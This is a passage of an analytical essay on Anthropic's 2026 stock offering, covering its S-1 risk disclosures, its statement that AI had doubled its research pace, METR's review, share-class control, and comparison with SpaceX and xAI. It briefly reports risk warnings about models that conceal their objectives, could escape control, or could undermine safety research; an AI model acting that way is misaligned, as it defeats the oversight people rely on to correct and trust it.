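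Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined filings from 50 companies and found no disclosures of dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic's warning about models that conceal their objectives would probably have counted as one.

Anthropic could hardly have left the subject out. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to Nolan. Investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on its first day of trading. The Supreme Court told judges in *Basic* to multiply probability by magnitude, and by that method even the lower figure gives shareholders an expected loss of about $150 billion.

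Some of the warnings describe events that have already happened. Anthropic wrote that attackers "have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with the help of AI, whereas Alphabet's AI risk factor describes only what might happen. Anthropic also described a safety commitment that had cost it business, the kind of promise that disclosure rules tend to reveal. It had refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic is fighting the designation in court, and warned investors that the dispute could harm its reputation and put off customers.

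The table lists the disclosures most useful for judging Anthropic's safety commitments. Anthropic had discussed some of these risks before, but never in a document that made it liable to public investors for mistakes.

| Subject | What Anthropic disclosed | Why it matters for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 | Outsiders can estimate what a delayed model would cost |
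| Computing | Commitments of $895.4 billion by the 2 November amendment | Anthropic needs rapid growth to pay for them |
| Internal use of AI | Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including on safety | A flawed model could undermine the work meant to catch flaws |
| Insurance | The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident | Victims and shareholders could bear most of the loss |
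| Voting | One share held by the founders carries 50.1 per cent of most votes | Public shareholders can't outvote them |
| Pace of research | Anthropic had once failed to notice an acceleration until afterward | Its safeguards may come too late |

The half-year figures come from coverage quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), and the computing figure comes from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

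Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic was. Nolan suggests that its risk disclosures may be the wildest ever from a company going public. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic downplayed both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Both could be right, because Nolan compares Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz compares it with its own earlier statements. If Mowshowitz is right, the offering led Anthropic to describe catastrophic risk more cautiously, though in more detail.

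The safety policy remains easy to change. Anthropic calls it voluntary on its website, and issued four more versions between February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause, and July. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. He also reports that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An investor who read those passages could not easily claim later that Anthropic had promised to put safety ahead of growth.

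### The threshold disclosure

The threshold Anthropic said it had met concerns AI speeding up AI research. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to reach it. One is to build a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. A doubling means that Anthropic's models improve as much in one year as they would normally have done in two.

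*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the relevant paragraph in the S-1. The table shows them alongside Anthropic's other statements.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | S-1 | It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and might not notice an acceleration until afterward |
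| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | Report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

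The last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

At least three things could have prompted the November statement: Anthropic's safety policy, an outside evaluation by METR, and securities law.

Without the policy, there would have been no threshold to meet. The policy also let Anthropic act on a forecast, which is sensible because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But the policy doesn't explain why the news came out in an S-1. Anthropic normally reports on its thresholds in risk reports, and two days after the amendment Zinner found no announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

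METR is a stronger candidate. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The twofold estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

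METR also read the unpublished version of the August risk report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic had written in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

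After that, it would have been awkward for Anthropic to keep telling investors that it had not designated any model as exceeding the threshold. But on 2 November, three days before METR published anything, Anthropic had already warned that it might soon meet the threshold. METR may still have influenced that warning, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's work and presumably saw drafts.

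Securities law best explains where and when Anthropic made the disclosure. Once Anthropic had decided that it had met the threshold, telling investors that it "may imminently" do so would have been misleading, as Alphabet's warnings about a possible data leak were when the leak had already happened. Investors suing under Section 11 would not have needed to prove intent. The 2 November amendment had corrected a similar problem by changing a warning that Anthropic might miss an acceleration into an admission that it had missed one. Companies must also be careful about publicity outside the prospectus while they are selling shares, which may be why Anthropic made no separate announcement.

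Securities law therefore probably explains why the public learned of the decision on 10 November. Anthropic's policy and METR's work explain why the company reached that decision better than securities law does. More evidence may come from the letters SEC staff send Anthropic in reviewing its S-1, which should show whether they asked about this paragraph. The staff publish such letters at least 20 business days after an S-1 takes effect, which for Anthropic means from about mid-December.

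Anthropic's disclosures are the strongest case so far for mandatory disclosure. In August, while still private, the company gave the public a more reassuring account than its unpublished report did. Three months later, with strict liability approaching, it disclosed that it had met the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had newer data by November and METR's findings were public.

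Zinner notes that the disclosure didn't identify the future models Anthropic had in mind, or estimate when or by how much they would speed up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A company's statement about what it expects is an opinion, so investors suing over it would have to meet the test in *Omnicare*, which was itself a Section 11 case.

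Meeting the threshold did not stop anything either. The policy calls for measures such as recording critical development work, watching for suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems, and assessing whether models are behaving as intended. Its more demanding steps are for the industry as a whole, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications", and sold its shares the following week.

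Many investors may have taken the disclosure as good news. If Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that speeds up research, reaching the threshold early suggests the plan is working. Securities law can force a company to reveal such a fact because it affects the value of the shares, but the law doesn't require anyone to treat the fact as a warning.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five kinds of shares with very different rights.

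| Holder | Shares | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders, through a company they own | One Class F share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of a minority of directors | None from this share |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Class T | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| Employees other than the founders | Class E | Certain limited matters | None from these shares |
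| Public shareholders | Class A | One per share | Yes |
| Mostly strategic business partners | Class N | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and are supposed to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. On paper, they have more power over safety than anyone outside management at Alphabet or Meta, because they can replace most of Anthropic's board without asking investors.

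Mowshowitz doubts that the trustees will use it that way. He calculates that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. He expects the founders to largely run the company until enough of them leave, and the trust to take over then. The trustees have not publicly removed a director over safety, so nobody knows how they would act if a commercially important model failed a test.

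Public shareholders can't elect a director the founders oppose, because the trust chooses the majority of the board and the founders have enough votes to choose the rest. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned investors about this difficulty. The founders' 50.1 per cent of the vote is fixed, so issuing more shares won't reduce it. A safety proposal they opposed could win at most 49.9 per cent, and doubling its certified support would give a low estimate of its support among outside shareholders.

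This arrangement makes Anthropic less exposed to impatient investors than Microsoft or Amazon are, but, as at Alphabet and Meta, it could protect reckless decisions as easily as cautious ones.

### Who could enforce a safety commitment

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of this obligation.

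Listing made this duty much easier to enforce. Under Delaware law, shareholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation need at least 2 per cent of its shares to sue over a breach of the duty. At a listed one, they need 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, listing therefore cut the requirement from $30 billion worth of shares to $2 million. A small pension fund could now bring such a suit on its own.

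A shareholder lawsuit over a board's safety decision would probably fail. The law protects a decision that directors make on good information and without a personal interest in the outcome, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. A board that weighed the danger of a model against the danger of falling behind less careful competitors would easily meet that standard. The members of the public whom the company is supposed to benefit can't sue under these rules unless they own shares.

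Anthropic must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The report could help someone check a safety commitment, because it must include facts as well as aims. But this duty comes from the company's legal form and applied before the listing.

Delaware now lets a company give up its public benefit status with the approval of its board and a majority of the votes, unless its charter requires more. Anthropic's founders hold enough votes to do this, so the trust's influence over the board would be the main obstacle.

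California's Attorney General, acting under SB 53, is probably still the most credible enforcer of Anthropic's commitments apart from the trust. The listing did give Anthropic's staff the federal whistleblower protection described earlier.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX's investors have even less influence. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 20 May, Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board. Elon Musk, the chief executive, can therefore choose most of the directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, even if he no longer has a majority of all votes. The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's board, by contrast, have no money at stake.

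Six days before the filing, three officials responsible for public pension funds that together manage more than $1 trillion objected to the terms reported in the press. The New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost Raise* (2026) records their warning that the structure would be the most favorable to management ever brought to US markets at this scale. SpaceX still completed the offering and kept Musk in control.

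*SpaceX (SPAX) IPO Gives Musk Majority Control While Investors Face Losses* (Scott, 2026) also describes investors' limited legal rights. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and since 2025 Texas has allowed listed companies to require shareholders to own up to 3 per cent of the shares before they bring a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3 per cent is $30 billion. Companies can also adopt the $1 million minimum for shareholder proposals described earlier, which would matter more if the SEC abolished Rule 14a-8. These limits apply only if a company adopts them, so anyone planning a suit or proposal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, would need to check SpaceX's charter and bylaws first.

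Companies could also limit fraud suits by requiring investors to take their claims to private arbitration. In September 2025 the SEC decided that it would no longer hold up an offering because of such a requirement. If a company also barred group claims, a small investor might have to pay for a case alone over a loss of a few hundred dollars. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, appears to have ruled out such requirements.

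xAI's place inside SpaceX weakens disclosure too. Whether a fact is material depends on the whole company, which also launches rockets and runs a satellite internet service. A failed safety test that would have been material to xAI on its own may matter much less to SpaceX, and its effect on the share price would be harder to detect. Listing through a larger parent therefore gives investors fewer chances to sue over AI safety than a separate listing would.

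Grok's record is the best test of SpaceX's risk factors. In January 2026, regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations after people used Grok to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. Readers can check whether each warning about harmful output in SpaceX's filings mentions what has already happened, as the courts expected of Alphabet and Facebook.

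### The dispute over Anthropic's listing

New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, also tried to slow Anthropic's offering, urging the company to pause until it had dealt with concerns about its governance, safety and pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. La República's *Anthropic inicia conversaciones con el Contralor de Nueva York* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened talks with him by 16 October. But on 2 November, a week after Anthropic published its S-1, he renewed his warnings, this time over weakened shareholder rights, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). The offering went ahead that month.

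Investors have more bargaining power before an offering than after it, because the company still needs buyers. Levine's failure to delay this offering suggests that even large pension funds have little influence when demand for the shares is strong.

On 18 November, the day before trading began, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want faster development. They accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause.

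Anthropic's answer to this kind of criticism is that unilateral commitments make no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". An executive said this when the company dropped the promise, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Critics can reply that Anthropic is one of the companies blazing ahead, and that its success makes an industry-wide slowdown harder to arrange.

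Whether or not the critics are right, Anthropic did most of what they object to while it was still private, so their objections are not yet evidence against going public.

A more direct objection is that public investors will push Anthropic to grow. According to Rijo, its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but growth slowed and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also highlights the rise in costs. The company's computing commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. It can meet them only by growing very quickly, and a long pause for safety would make that growth much harder.

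But Anthropic took on those commitments before it had any public shareholders. It also had about $131 billion on hand before the offering, according to Mowshowitz, so it doesn't depend on the share price to pay next year's bills. Its suppliers probably put more pressure on it than investors who can't outvote the founders. Employees differ from those investors because many of them own shares that they will be able to sell, and a founder who ordered a pause would visibly cut the value of their savings.

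Critics also argue that a warning about human extinction binds nobody, and legally they are right. Anthropic can warn that its models may escape its control and still release them, and the warning makes it harder for investors to complain afterward. Anthropic's best reply is that its protection comes from the trust and from the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit, and that the S-1 only has to describe them accurately.

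### What to look for in 2027

By 6 December, Anthropic's shares had traded on only 11 days. They rose on the first day, so investors were willing to buy after reading about existential risk and the threshold. We can't infer from the rise whether investors disbelieved the warnings, thought other companies would cause the same risks anyway, or were pleased that the research was going faster.

SpaceX has been listed for about six months, but the scorecards described earlier can't show whether xAI has improved, because the latest one only uses evidence collected before the offering.

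Neither company has filed a 10-K yet. The first ones should be due by the end of March 2027, and Anthropic's will show whether it keeps its specific warnings once the S-1's strict liability no longer applies to new statements. If Anthropic cuts the passages on concealed objectives and the pace of research to something like Alphabet's two paragraphs, the offering will have produced the candor and ordinary reporting will not have maintained it.

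Shareholder votes could take longer, because Nasdaq gives a newly listed company until a year after the end of its first financial year to hold an annual meeting. Anthropic could wait until December 2027 to hold one.

Another change to Anthropic's safety policy would be the most informative event. If Anthropic weakens the policy again, researchers can check whether the company explains the change in its next report to shareholders, whether the share price moves, and whether anyone sues.
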